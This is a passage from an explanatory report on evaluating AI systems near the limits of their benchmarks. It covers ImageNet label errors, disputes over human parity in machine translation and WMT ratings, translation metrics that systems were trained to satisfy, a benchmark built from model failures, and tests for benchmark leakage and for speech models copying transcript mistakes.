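1. The answer means the same as the label or includes it, as "tusker" includes "African elephant". This counts as correct.
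2. The answer names another object that experts found in the picture. This also counts as correct.
3. The answer and a valid label belong to the same group of easily confused categories, such as brass instruments. The researchers defined 161 such groups by hand.
4. The picture seems to show something similar to the answer that has no ImageNet category. The software checks this by finding similar training images and asking another model to name the object.
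5. Vasudevan's panel had marked the object as an unusual example of its category.
6. The answer often appears together with a valid label in other pictures, as skis do with ski masks.

Any error left at the end counts as severe. Across 962 models, the share of severe errors fell as top-1 accuracy rose. For man-made objects, it fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed 80%. The rate of severe errors therefore fell faster than the overall error rate. For example, if a model's error rate fell from 10% to 5% and the severe share from 30% to 20%, the rate of severe errors would fall from 3% to 1%, a reduction of two-thirds.

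This trend is good evidence that recent gains on ImageNet don't come only from learning its labelling habits, since that alone would probably not reduce the share of errors that are severe. But because the trend covers 962 models of very different quality, it is weak evidence about a gap of a few tenths of a point between two leading models. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes and 36% of Greedy Soups' were major, a difference that could be chance. The trend is also compatible with a measurement ceiling, since a score can keep rising with real ability until it reaches that ceiling, and with the ReaL results, in which stronger models had improved by less than the original labels suggested.

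The software's criterion for a severe error differs from the panel's. The software labelled 62 of ViT-3B's 378 confirmed mistakes severe, while the panel rated 155 major. For the other 316, the software's category matched the panel's 73% of the time. Peychev and colleagues examined the 85 disagreements and thought the panel was clearly right in only 32. A more serious concern is that the categories come from a study of two very accurate models. Weaker models' errors may fit these categories less well and be labelled "severe" for that reason, which would exaggerate the trend.

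### Relabelled ImageNet in 2026

Estimates of how many errors remain depend heavily on who writes the labels. Volkov and colleagues scored the same answers against their own labels and several older sets, including the expert lists by Shankar's group and labels that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues collected for 10,000 images in 2020. For each set, the table leaves out images with no valid label.

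| Labels | Images | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50,000 | 90.7% | 71.3% |
| ReaL | 46,837 | 91.4% | 77.5% |
| Shankar's group | 19,549 | 96.3% | 78.2% |
| Tsipras's group | 9,684 | 84.7% | 73.9% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 48,114 | 91.4% | 77.6% |

EVA-02's error rate is 3.7% according to one set of labels and 15.3% according to another. Its accuracy on the original labels is about 91% on all the smaller sets, so differences in image difficulty don't explain the gap. Part of the gap probably comes from the labeling procedures. Shankar's experts judged whether a model's answer was acceptable, while Volkov and colleagues asked annotators to label the objects that stand out at first sight. An expert might accept "window shade" as an answer for a cluttered office even if few people would have listed it.

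Even so, some errors are hard to blame on the labels. Volkov and colleagues found 28,685 images whose only valid label is the original one. EVA-02 gets 3.1% of these wrong, or nearly 900 images.

A simpler way to avoid disputed labels is to drop the images that have them. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) used a "Cleaner" subset, which keeps about 73% of the test images and leaves out those whose labels annotators disagreed on. But the removed images tend to be harder, so a higher score on the subset doesn't show how much bad labels had lowered the original score.

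Correcting the labels raises the scores of multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, more than those of specialist classifiers, but the classifier EVA-02 still leads GPT-5.4 by 13.7 points under the new labels. On images where the new labels contradict the original label and leave only one valid answer, GPT-5.4 scores 46% and EVA-02 scores 36%.

The way researchers ask the question can matter even more. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 625 images. The model scored 99.6% when choosing from four randomly selected options, 90.7% when the wrong options were easy to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when given the full list of 1,000 categories. The same model on the same images saturates the first version of the test but is far from saturating the last.

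Some models also give answers that aren't on the list of categories. LLaVA-OneVision did so for 27% of images. Matching these answers to the nearest category raised its accuracy on the original labels from 43.4% to 52.7%, so a change in scoring can look like an improvement in the model.

### How to review the remaining mistakes

The following procedure combines the strengths of these studies and avoids their main gaps.

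1. **Write down the rules first.** Decide whether any visible object counts or only prominent ones, and which categories mean the same thing. Save the answers of an old and a new system so that both can go through the same review.

2. **Sample answers scored as correct as well as those scored as wrong.** Review all of each system's supposed mistakes if there are only a few hundred, and a random sample of its other answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* shows how much this can matter. On the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, adding newly found labels while keeping the wrong ones raised the best model's score by 8.0 points. Removing the wrong labels too left a gain of only 1.0 point.

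3. **Hide where each answer came from.** Show the original label and the systems' answers in random order, without names or confidence scores. Kisel and colleagues did this when they rechecked about 1,500 difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels. In about half of the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

4. **Test the reviewers.** Mix in images whose correct label is already known, and repeat some images later. One annotator in *Hard or Mislabeled?* never rejected a correct label in such a test but accepted 29% of the wrong ones, so the raw results understated label error. AI reviewers need the same test. On random ImageNet images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol together caught only 47% of the wrong labels.

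5. **Vote first, then discuss.** Have several reviewers judge each image independently before they talk about disagreements. Bring in specialists for animals and other categories that are hard to tell apart.

6. **Record category and severity separately.** Confusing two similar categories can be a trivial mistake or an obvious one. Severity depends on both the picture and the answer, so a new answer to an old picture needs a new rating.

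7. **Report a range for unclear cases.** Calculate the result once with all of them counted as correct and once with all of them counted as wrong. If the new system makes fewer major mistakes than the old one either way, the improvement doesn't depend on how the reviewers settled the doubtful images.

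## Translation: measuring systems that match or beat the reference

A paragraph has too many good translations for anyone to list them all, whereas experts can list nearly every valid label for a photograph. Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday". One system writes "On Monday, the minister stepped down", which is correct, and another writes "The minister resigned on Sunday", which is wrong. A simple metric that counts two-word sequences shared with the reference gives the wrong translation a higher score, because three of its four sequences match, compared with two of five for the correct one.

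Metrics like this worked reasonably well while machine translation was poor. A text full of mistakes is far from any good reference, so getting closer to the reference usually meant making fewer mistakes. Once a system makes about as few mistakes as the translator, most of the remaining distance comes from legitimate choices of wording, and the score depends largely on whether the system's wording resembles that translator's. Even a flawless translation would not match the reference exactly, so the measurement ceiling is below a perfect match. The gap depends on how much two excellent translations of the same text differ, which varies from text to text.

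### Microsoft's parity claim and its re-evaluations

The alternative is to ask people to rate the translations. In 2018, soon after neural systems had replaced phrase-based ones, Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people do. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human ratings of a system's translations and human ratings of human translations of the same texts. Bilingual crowd workers scored single sentences, and their scores for Microsoft's best systems did not differ significantly from their scores for professional translators.

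Under this definition, a small or noisy test makes parity easier to reach, because it is less likely to detect a significant difference. But the main criticism of Microsoft's study was about the choice of texts and how they were shown to raters.

Only about half of the test's 2,000 or so Chinese sentences came from Chinese news. The rest were Chinese translations of English news, and translated text tends to be simpler and more literal, which makes it easier to translate again. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, asked people to rank the human translations against Microsoft's. The human translations were significantly better on sentences from Chinese news, but there was no significant difference on sentences originally written in English. In the same study, professional translators agreed with each other more often than non-experts did and distinguished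 human from machine translation more clearly.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) used only Chinese news, and all their raters were professional translators. The raters saw either single sentences or whole articles and chose between the human translation and Microsoft's.

| Raters judged | They saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
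|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of meaning | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy of meaning | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Quality of the English | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Quality of the English | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The machine's small lead in accuracy on single sentences was not significant, but the human translators had a significant lead on whole articles. Raters who see one sentence at a time will miss errors such as two different names for the same company, because each sentence can look fine on its own. Machines that translate one sentence at a time are especially likely to make these errors.

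Several of these researchers later co-wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in Microsoft's machine translations. They recommended that parity tests have professional translators rate translations of whole documents originally written in the source language.

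*Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020), another parity study from the same year, met more of these conditions. It compared a system with a professional agency on English news translated into Czech, and raters saw the surrounding text. They found that the system preserved meaning significantly better but that the agency's translations were more fluent. A system can therefore reach parity in accuracy before it does in fluency.

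### How human references have ranked since 2022

At WMT, raters score the human reference as if it were another system. Kim and colleagues examined campaigns in which raters marked and classified every error. The reference ranked first in five of the six campaigns from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. For English to German, the only language pair included in all three years, the best reference ranked first in 2022 and 2023 and sixth in 2024.

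This is more likely due to better systems than to worse translators. The share of segments with a marked error is a poor guide to how a reference ranked. The 2022 English–Chinese reference had errors in 86% of segments and still came first, while the 2024 English–Spanish reference had errors in only 19% and came eighth. Raters and guidelines differ between campaigns, so ranks within a campaign are more informative than error counts across campaigns.

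WMT's 2025 results don't support the claim in the title of Kim and colleagues' study, that human references are no longer the best translation, as a general rule. Raters again classified every error for two language pairs. The human reference came first for Japanese to Chinese, where it had been second the year before, and tied for first with two systems for English to Korean. Kocmi and colleagues found the human reference in the winning group for six of the 15 language pairs that had one, and it was alone there for five of those six. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest system overall, matched or beat the human reference in 10 of the 15.

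The table shows average scores out of 100 for some of the pairs. The last column is for Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led the automatic ranking in all of them.

| From English to | Human reference | Rank of the reference | Best system | Automatic leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 1 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 1 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 1 | 77.0 | 3.2 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 3–4 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
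| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 5–8 | 90.3 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 9–11 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 11–13 | 88.4 | 88.2 |

The human reference led the best system by 10 points in Icelandic and trailed it by 13 in Russian. Part of this difference is unrelated to the systems, because different agencies wrote the references and different groups of people did the scoring. Kocmi and colleagues point out that WMT's references may go through less revision than a published book or a sworn translation. Beating one of them shows parity with ordinary commercial translation, much as Microsoft's speech result showed parity with routine transcription. Some rankings also depend on very few people. A single annotator provided all the scores for English to Czech, and another did so for Czech to German.

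### Systems trained on the metrics that score them

Shy-hunyuan-MT's score of 3.2 for Egyptian Arabic shows the largest disagreement between metrics and human raters in the 2025 results. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of Egyptian Arabic, and metrics that do not take the target language as input would probably miss this error. The disagreement was smaller for other languages. Shy-hunyuan-MT was a strong system, but the metrics made it look like the best. Human raters ranked it second for Czech and Russian, fifth for Icelandic and between eighth and twelfth for Japanese.

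According to Kocmi and colleagues, its training may be the reason. Its developers had trained it to score well on XCOMET and with an AI judge, and the automatic ranking used metrics closely related to both. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had already warned that the automatic ranking could favour systems that use metrics to choose among several translations. Either technique can raise a metric's score by more than it improves the translation. Dropping the human reference does not solve the problem, since three of the five metrics in the automatic ranking did not use one.

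Metrics are particularly weak at telling good translations apart. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared three reference-free metrics with WMT's 2025 human ratings. The metrics agreed with the raters on which of two translations was better only 56% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. XCOMET also marked 6.8 errors per paragraph, while a human annotator marked 0.7.

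Kanojia and colleagues then used such metrics to build substitute references for WMT's 2026 test. Seven AI models translated 3,277 documents, and the team used the metrics to select one version of each. In the first attempt, the selected text was in the wrong language for about 145 documents. This happened in 54 of the 198 English-to-Kazakh documents, nearly always because fluent Russian had scored best on the metrics.

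The researchers added a penalty for translations in the wrong language, and WMT's raters later scored the metric's new selections. Where the metric had chosen a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the raters scored it within about two points of the contest's six strongest systems. Where it had chosen one by a smaller open model, they scored it 14 to 17 points below those systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on both groups of texts, so the texts where the metric chose the smaller model were no harder. The metric had often chosen a worse translation over a better one.

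These substitute references were still about as good as human ones for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by how closely their output matched each kind of reference. Agreement with the human raters' ranking was 0.83 for the substitutes and 0.82 for the human references, where 1 means identical order. But these figures mostly reflect how well the references separate strong systems from weak ones, which is easy. The substitutes clearly distorted the top of the ranking. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of them, came first, although the human raters put it eighth.

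Mistakes in a reference can also mislead a metric. Kim and colleagues tested this by scoring the same machine translation against a sound reference and a damaged one. For each of three languages, they damaged 705 references in seven ways, such as reversing a negation or replacing names. A metric failed if it scored the translation higher against the damaged reference. Replaced names caused the most failures, with rates of 98% for chrF, 27% for XCOMET and 23% for MetricX, another learned metric. They also reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine systems.

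According to the study's abstract, no metric detects wrong names, but XCOMET and MetricX results were at least as good with the sound reference as with the damaged one about three-quarters of the time. The chrF result is hard to interpret because scores rose by 43 points on average with the damaged references, and changing a few names can't bring a reference that much closer to a translation. The damaged references probably differed from the sound ones in other ways.

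### WMT's side-by-side ratings in 2026

WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system in its 2026 evaluation except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Many language pairs would have no human reference. Raters would see several translations of the same text together instead of one at a time.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this method on English texts translated into Japanese for WMT's 2025 contest. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. They took 78 seconds per segment when they saw one translation at a time and 54 seconds when they saw three together. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17.

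The human translation, which had been alone in first place in the official 2025 results, did not come first in the new ratings:

| Translation | Official 2025 score | New ratings, one at a time | New ratings, three at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 89.2 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Algharb | 85.7 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| Claude 4 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 78.9 |

The new ratings cover only 97 segments, and Zouhar and colleagues do not report whether the gaps are significant. A two-point lead could easily be chance when raters differ by 17 points on a single segment. But the human translation went from 3.4 points ahead of Gemini to 4.9 behind when the sample, raters and instructions changed and the translations stayed the same. If a parity claim rests on a gap of this size, the evaluation needs to be repeated with other raters.

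The ratings WMT released from its 2026 contest contain more than 560,000 marked errors in the output of 48 systems. Kanojia and colleagues analyzed 16 language pairs and found that translations people wrote from scratch had the highest average score. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth when scores were averaged over segments and second when they were averaged over documents. The ranks differ because a spoken document counted as a single segment, whereas one software document could contain 37. Averaging over segments therefore gives much more weight to software, while averaging over documents gives more weight to speech, where the corrected translations did well.

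The human translators' first place in 2026 is less impressive than it looks, because human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs, while many systems competed in more. Human translators had also come first in 2025 in three of those six: English to Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. A fair comparison would use only texts that both the humans and the leading systems had translated.

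An AI judge ranked the two kinds of human translation in the opposite order from the human ratings. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes the judge, which scores translations without a reference. It gave corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3 and translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Either the corrected translations were more polished, or the judge was more lenient with text that stays close to the structure of the source. The human ratings support the second explanation, although the two kinds of translation did not cover exactly the same language pairs.

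### Can raters judge translations better than their own?

Raters can mark only the errors they recognize. Suppose a human translation of a page contains three obvious errors and one subtle one, and a machine translation contains one obvious error and six subtle ones. A rater who sees only the obvious errors will prefer the machine translation, although it has seven errors and the human one has four. This problem gets worse as systems stop making obvious errors.

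More skilled raters reach different conclusions. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in translations that crowd workers had already rated for WMT. Unlike the crowd workers, the professionals clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones.

But expert ratings don't always favour human translations. After WMT's 2025 contest, a researcher with translation experience re-rated 40 documents in Serbian. The official raters had missed some nonexistent words and marked some correct passages as errors. The researcher thought the official scores for the human translation might have been too low, but still found it clearly worse than Gemini's.

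The same researcher marked passages that were exceptionally natural and idiomatic. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, about 3.5% in Gemini's and 1% or less in most of the others. A method that only counts errors gives no credit for such passages, so an error-free translation can score well even if it loses the author's voice. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this as one reason why literary texts, surprisingly, got the highest scores.

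People can often recognize a good translation that they could not have written, so a rater doesn't have to be a better translator than the system. Organizers can test whether a particular group of raters is good enough by inserting errors of known severity into good translations and counting how many the raters find. If the raters miss most of the subtle errors, a tie between human and machine shows only that the two make similar numbers of obvious ones.

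### Choosing texts that are hard to translate

Easy texts can also make unequal systems look equal. For the news, speech and social media parts of its 2025 test, WMT kept only the documents that a model predicted, from the source text alone, would be hardest to translate. It had too few literary texts to filter them by difficulty. The organizers then read the documents chosen by the model and removed any that were garbled. They gave raters the half of the finished test on which the systems' translations differed most, so that raters spent less time scoring near-identical translations.

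This method doesn't depend on the mistakes of any competing system, so it doesn't directly handicap any of them. But its predictions come from past ratings, and texts that were hard for earlier systems may no longer be hard for new ones. Many systems still scored close together on the harder test. For English to Ukrainian, 12 systems and the human reference scored between 85 and 91.

The sampling probably made the test harder, since the unfiltered literary texts got the highest scores. It is unclear how much harder, because WMT did not include a random sample of ordinary texts for comparison. Speech got the lowest scores, but some of the difficulty was in recognizing the speech. The systems received automatic transcripts with recognition errors, although they could also use the audio, while the raters judged the translations against the original videos. Difficult texts are also harder for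 human translators, so using them does not guarantee better references.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

In September 2026, a large group of researchers released a test that consists entirely of texts that AI models mistranslate. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests are too easy to explain why the public still considers machine translation unreliable. Their Last Translation Benchmark has 3,456 items in 109 languages. Most are short texts, and about 5% use images, audio or video. Anyone can contribute an item through a website:

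1. The contributor enters a text and a correct translation of it.
2. Up to ten models translate the text, and the contributor looks for errors that several of them make.
3. The contributor writes one or more verification rules, which state what a translation must get right.
4. An AI model checks every translation against each rule. If ten models have translated the text, at least eight must break a rule, and the contributor's own translation must pass.
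5. Another contributor who knows both languages checks that the errors matter and that an expert translator could have avoided them.

In one item, the system must translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. The leading models used a word for female nurses, which the rule forbids, although the sentence makes clear that the nurses are men. In another item, the source is the Italian for "How do you say 'formaggio' in English?" Most models also translated "formaggio", producing "How do you say cheese in English?"

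The rules make scoring easier because they specify exactly which error the AI model checking a translation should look for. The table gives results on 911 especially difficult text items for models available by the summer of 2026. The ranges show how much the pass rate varied across the six AI models that did the checking. The last column gives MetricX scores computed without a reference, rescaled so that higher is better.

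| Translator | Items passed | MetricX score |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 90–100% | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28–36% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15–23% | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11–16% | 81.6 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 82.8 |

Google Translate has the highest MetricX score in this table, and the human contributors have the lowest. The contributors' pass rate is high partly because they wrote the rules and their translations had to pass them. But 22 independent bilingual annotators who didn't see the rules also preferred the contributors' work. On a sample of 317 items, they gave the human translations 81 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77 and Google Translate 39.

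The annotators then scored the translations again with the rules in front of them. The human translations rose to 91 points and Gemini's fell to 68, so the gap grew from 4 points to 23. The annotators may have missed errors when they scored without the rules, in which case ordinary human ratings are too high for the best systems. Or they may have noticed the errors but considered them minor until the rules gave them more weight. Zouhar and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Asking annotators to list the errors they notice before they see the rules would help settle the question.

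Another experiment shows that the models failed most of these items because they didn't recognize the difficulty. When the researchers gave several models the rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it reached only 13%. Some of the rules nearly give away the answer, so the 90% overstates the models' ability, but the models could usually produce an acceptable translation once they knew what the difficulty was.

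### Reading a test built from failures

A low first score on such a test results from how its makers chose the items. If at least eight of ten models must fail on every item, the ten models' average pass rate can't exceed 20%, however good they are. Contributors could fill the benchmark whether models mistranslate one ordinary sentence in ten or one in ten thousand, though they would have to search longer in the second case. The contributors made an average of ten translation attempts per submitted item.

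The items therefore show that weaknesses exist but not how common they are. Zouhar and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of typical quality. Some items are unlikely to come up in normal use, such as translating an English sentence without vowels into a German sentence without vowels. To measure how often users encounter errors, researchers need a random sample of the texts people translate.

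A low first score isn't a sign of a capability plateau either, because there is no earlier score to compare it with. Even the first increase can mislead if the benchmark was built from one model's errors. Suppose two equally good models each mistranslate 50 of 1,000 sentences, and 20 of these are the same. On a benchmark of the 50 sentences that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%. If the second model were released a year later, its score would look like a large improvement in translation.

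Contributors selected items to try to defeat models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a new model could outscore those models partly because nobody selected items against it. Comparing successive models that played no part in the selection is fairer. If they improved from 45% to 60% and then to 75% on the same items, that would be good evidence of progress on these kinds of difficulty. If several generations stayed near 45%, that would suggest a real obstacle, since the human translations show that much higher scores are possible. With 911 items, the margin of error on a score near 45% is about three points either way, so the test could detect gains much smaller than 15 points.

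These comparisons must use one fixed version of the benchmark, because its makers plan to keep it difficult by adding items and updating the models that contributors test them on. Each new version will then contain texts that the newest models get wrong, so a chart of the best score across versions could hide steady improvement, as on the Open ASR Leaderboard.

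## Checking whether systems have learned the test

Benchmark optimization raises a score without improving performance on the task, so it can make a capability plateau look like progress. It can happen in three ways.

Test items sometimes get into the training data. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) points out that the documentation of one Swiss German speech recognizer lists the "All Swiss German Dialects Test Set" as training data. A language model's output can also reveal such leaks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test and their answers. It reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

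When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and its rank fell from first to last among the four models. That rule is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a leaked problem without having seen it. On GSM8K the adjusted score was 17%, but only 20% of the problems had no detected leak, so the model solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. Unless many leaks escaped detection, most of its skill on GSM8K is real.

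Developers can also overfit a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a system and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose 100 versions all have a true accuracy of 90% and make their errors independently. On a test with 10,000 items, the highest score will be about 90.75% by chance. Real versions share most of their errors, so one round of selection raises the score by less than this, but developers may repeat the process for years.

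Finally, a system can learn the conventions of a benchmark, such as which words its transcribers leave out. The Swiss German study describes another model that reached a WER of 12.1% after training on 1,033 hours of speech, about half of it from the research group that made the test. No sentence appeared in both the training data and the test, but the transcription conventions were the same.

Leaks and lucky selection give no advantage on new test items. Learned conventions are harder to detect because they still help if the new items follow the same conventions.

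### Eleven speech models and three probes

The most detailed evidence on learned conventions comes from *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (August 2026), which examines 11 open speech recognition models. It was published by Hume AI, a company that sells voice AI but made none of the models tested. Hume has an interest in finding fault with public benchmarks. A month earlier, in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), it introduced its own benchmark and argued that withheld test sets are necessary. But it released the code for the August study, and annotations by another company support the main result.

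That result concerns mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, the test of European Parliament speeches. The researchers ran four of the models and flagged each place where all four contradicted the reference in the same way. This flagged 1,113 errors, affecting about 3% of the reference words and 40% of the clips. In 586 cases the reference had a wrong word, in 441 it lacked a word, and in 86 it had an extra one. Artificial Analysis had corrected part of the test by hand, and 93% of the errors flagged in that part also appear in its corrections.

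The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of these mistakes. Models with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

Four of the five models with low rates were on the panel that helped to flag the errors. This may have favoured them, because the panel could not flag a mistake that its members copied. The human corrections avoid this problem and give nearly the same order. On those corrections, the six leading models reproduced 38% to 52% of the mistakes, and the other five reproduced 7% to 19%.

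If 3% of the reference words are wrong, copying 30% of the mistakes lowers a model's WER by about 0.9 points, and copying 10% lowers it by 0.3. Copying therefore lowered the six leaders' WER by between 0.2 and 0.9 points more than the others'. The closest scores in the two groups are 0.7 points apart, so copying could explain much of some models' lead.

The wrong words in the original transcripts also put the test's measurement ceiling at a WER of about 3%. A system can score below that only by reproducing the mistakes, so a WER of 2% against those transcripts would be a sign of benchmark optimization. Against Artificial Analysis's corrected transcripts, the best systems have a WER of 1.7% to 1.8%, which they can achieve without reproducing mistakes.

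In another probe, the researchers silenced every mention of a number in a clip and checked whether the model still wrote it. On LibriSpeech's audiobooks, the top models restored about 40% of the silenced numbers. A model can sometimes guess a number from the rest of the sentence, but the rate for Cohere's Transcribe rose from 27% to 36% when the researchers counted only the 62 VoxPopuli numbers that were hardest to guess from the text.

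The remaining probe tests spelling. VoxPopuli's transcripts always use "Mr", while LibriSpeech's use "Mister". The researchers measured how often each model matched each dataset's spelling and took the lower of the two rates. A model that always writes "Mr" gets 0%, and one that chooses at random gets at most 50%. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50%. Eight did so on pairs such as "anyone" and the older "any one". Both forms occur within LibriSpeech, so these models were responding to differences between individual recordings. Matching a spelling is less serious than copying a mistake, since both spellings are correct.

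### What triggers the copying

A model might reproduce a transcriber's mistake because the word is hard to recognize in the audio. Parliamentary courtesies are evidence against this explanation. Speakers often begin with "Thank you, Mr President", and VoxPopuli's transcripts systematically leave out the "Thank you". When the six leading models received whole clips, five never wrote "Thank you" and the sixth did so 6% of the time. When they received only the opening words of the clips, the same models wrote it 67% to 100% of the time. The models could therefore recognize the courtesy, but almost always left it out when the rest of the clip was present.

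The researchers then had a speech synthesizer read the same sentences in different voices. The models copied mistakes about as often from cloned voices of VoxPopuli's test speakers as from the original recordings. Many copied fewer from generic voices. The researchers also cloned the voices of people who spoke in the European Parliament in June 2026, after developers had finished training all 11 models. The rates for these voices were often closer to the rates for generic voices. The sentences were the same each time, so something in the sound of the benchmark's recordings must have made the models more likely to copy the mistakes.

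Two further controls used real recordings. In one, the researchers added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of each VoxPopuli clip. In the other, they tested the models on new recordings from June 2026, collected using VoxPopuli's procedure and with the same kinds of transcript errors. The table shows the share of errors each model copied.

| Model | VoxPopuli | VoxPopuli with conversation added | Fresh 2026 recordings |
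|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| NVIDIA Canary-Qwen | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet v2 | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Other five models | 2–9% | 2–4% | 7–14% |

The added conversation stopped most of the copying in five of the six leading models, although the speech in the original clip had not changed. Adding more VoxPopuli speech instead made no difference.

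The results on the fresh recordings were less clear. Phi-4's rate stayed the same, and four of the five other models copied more than before, perhaps because the new errors were easier to make by mishearing the audio. But the average gap between the six leaders and the rest shrank from 17 points to 4, which suggests most of the leaders' extra copying was specific to the old test.

Copying also made the transcripts worse. In Cohere's model and the two NVIDIA models, the researchers suppressed most of the copying by removing one pattern from the model's internal activity. On the clips with flagged errors, WER then rose against the original transcripts but fell by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones. The models could therefore transcribe these clips more accurately than they had, but the benchmark gave better scores to their less accurate transcripts.

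The study did not establish why the models copied the errors. About 40% of VoxPopuli's test speakers also appear in its public training data, but the leading models copied 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the others, so familiar voices are an unlikely explanation. Leaked transcripts and repeatedly selecting models by their test scores both remain possible explanations. Most of the models that copied heavily had trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3-ASR, which copied 9% of the errors, had trained on 40 million. With only 11 models, this is weak evidence that more data prevents copying.

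### New images for ImageNet

Years of work on one image classification test set distorted results much less than many researchers had feared. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet set, called ImageNetV2, came from the same website and period as the original images, and crowdworkers checked it under the original instructions.

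| Test | Classifier | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

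Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the old ones for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, but the classifiers' ranking largely held. Chance can't explain the drop on ImageNet, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. The remaining explanations are overfitting to the old images and a difference between the old and new ones. If overfitting were the main cause, the newer classifiers should have lost the most, since they built on more years of tuning against the same test. Instead, each point gained on the old images went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

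Those ratios are less conclusive than they look, because harder images tend to cost a very accurate classifier fewer points. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Raising μ makes every image harder by the same amount.

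On CIFAR-10, an increase in difficulty that lowers the weakest method's accuracy from 85.6% to 73.1% would lower the best classifier's from 98.4% to 95.5%, which is exactly what it scored. Harder images are therefore enough to explain the pattern without overfitting. On ImageNet, the increase in difficulty that matches AlexNet's drop in accuracy would put PNASNet at 73.7%, but it scored 72.2%. Overfitting could account for the 1.5-point difference, though that is barely more than the sampling error.

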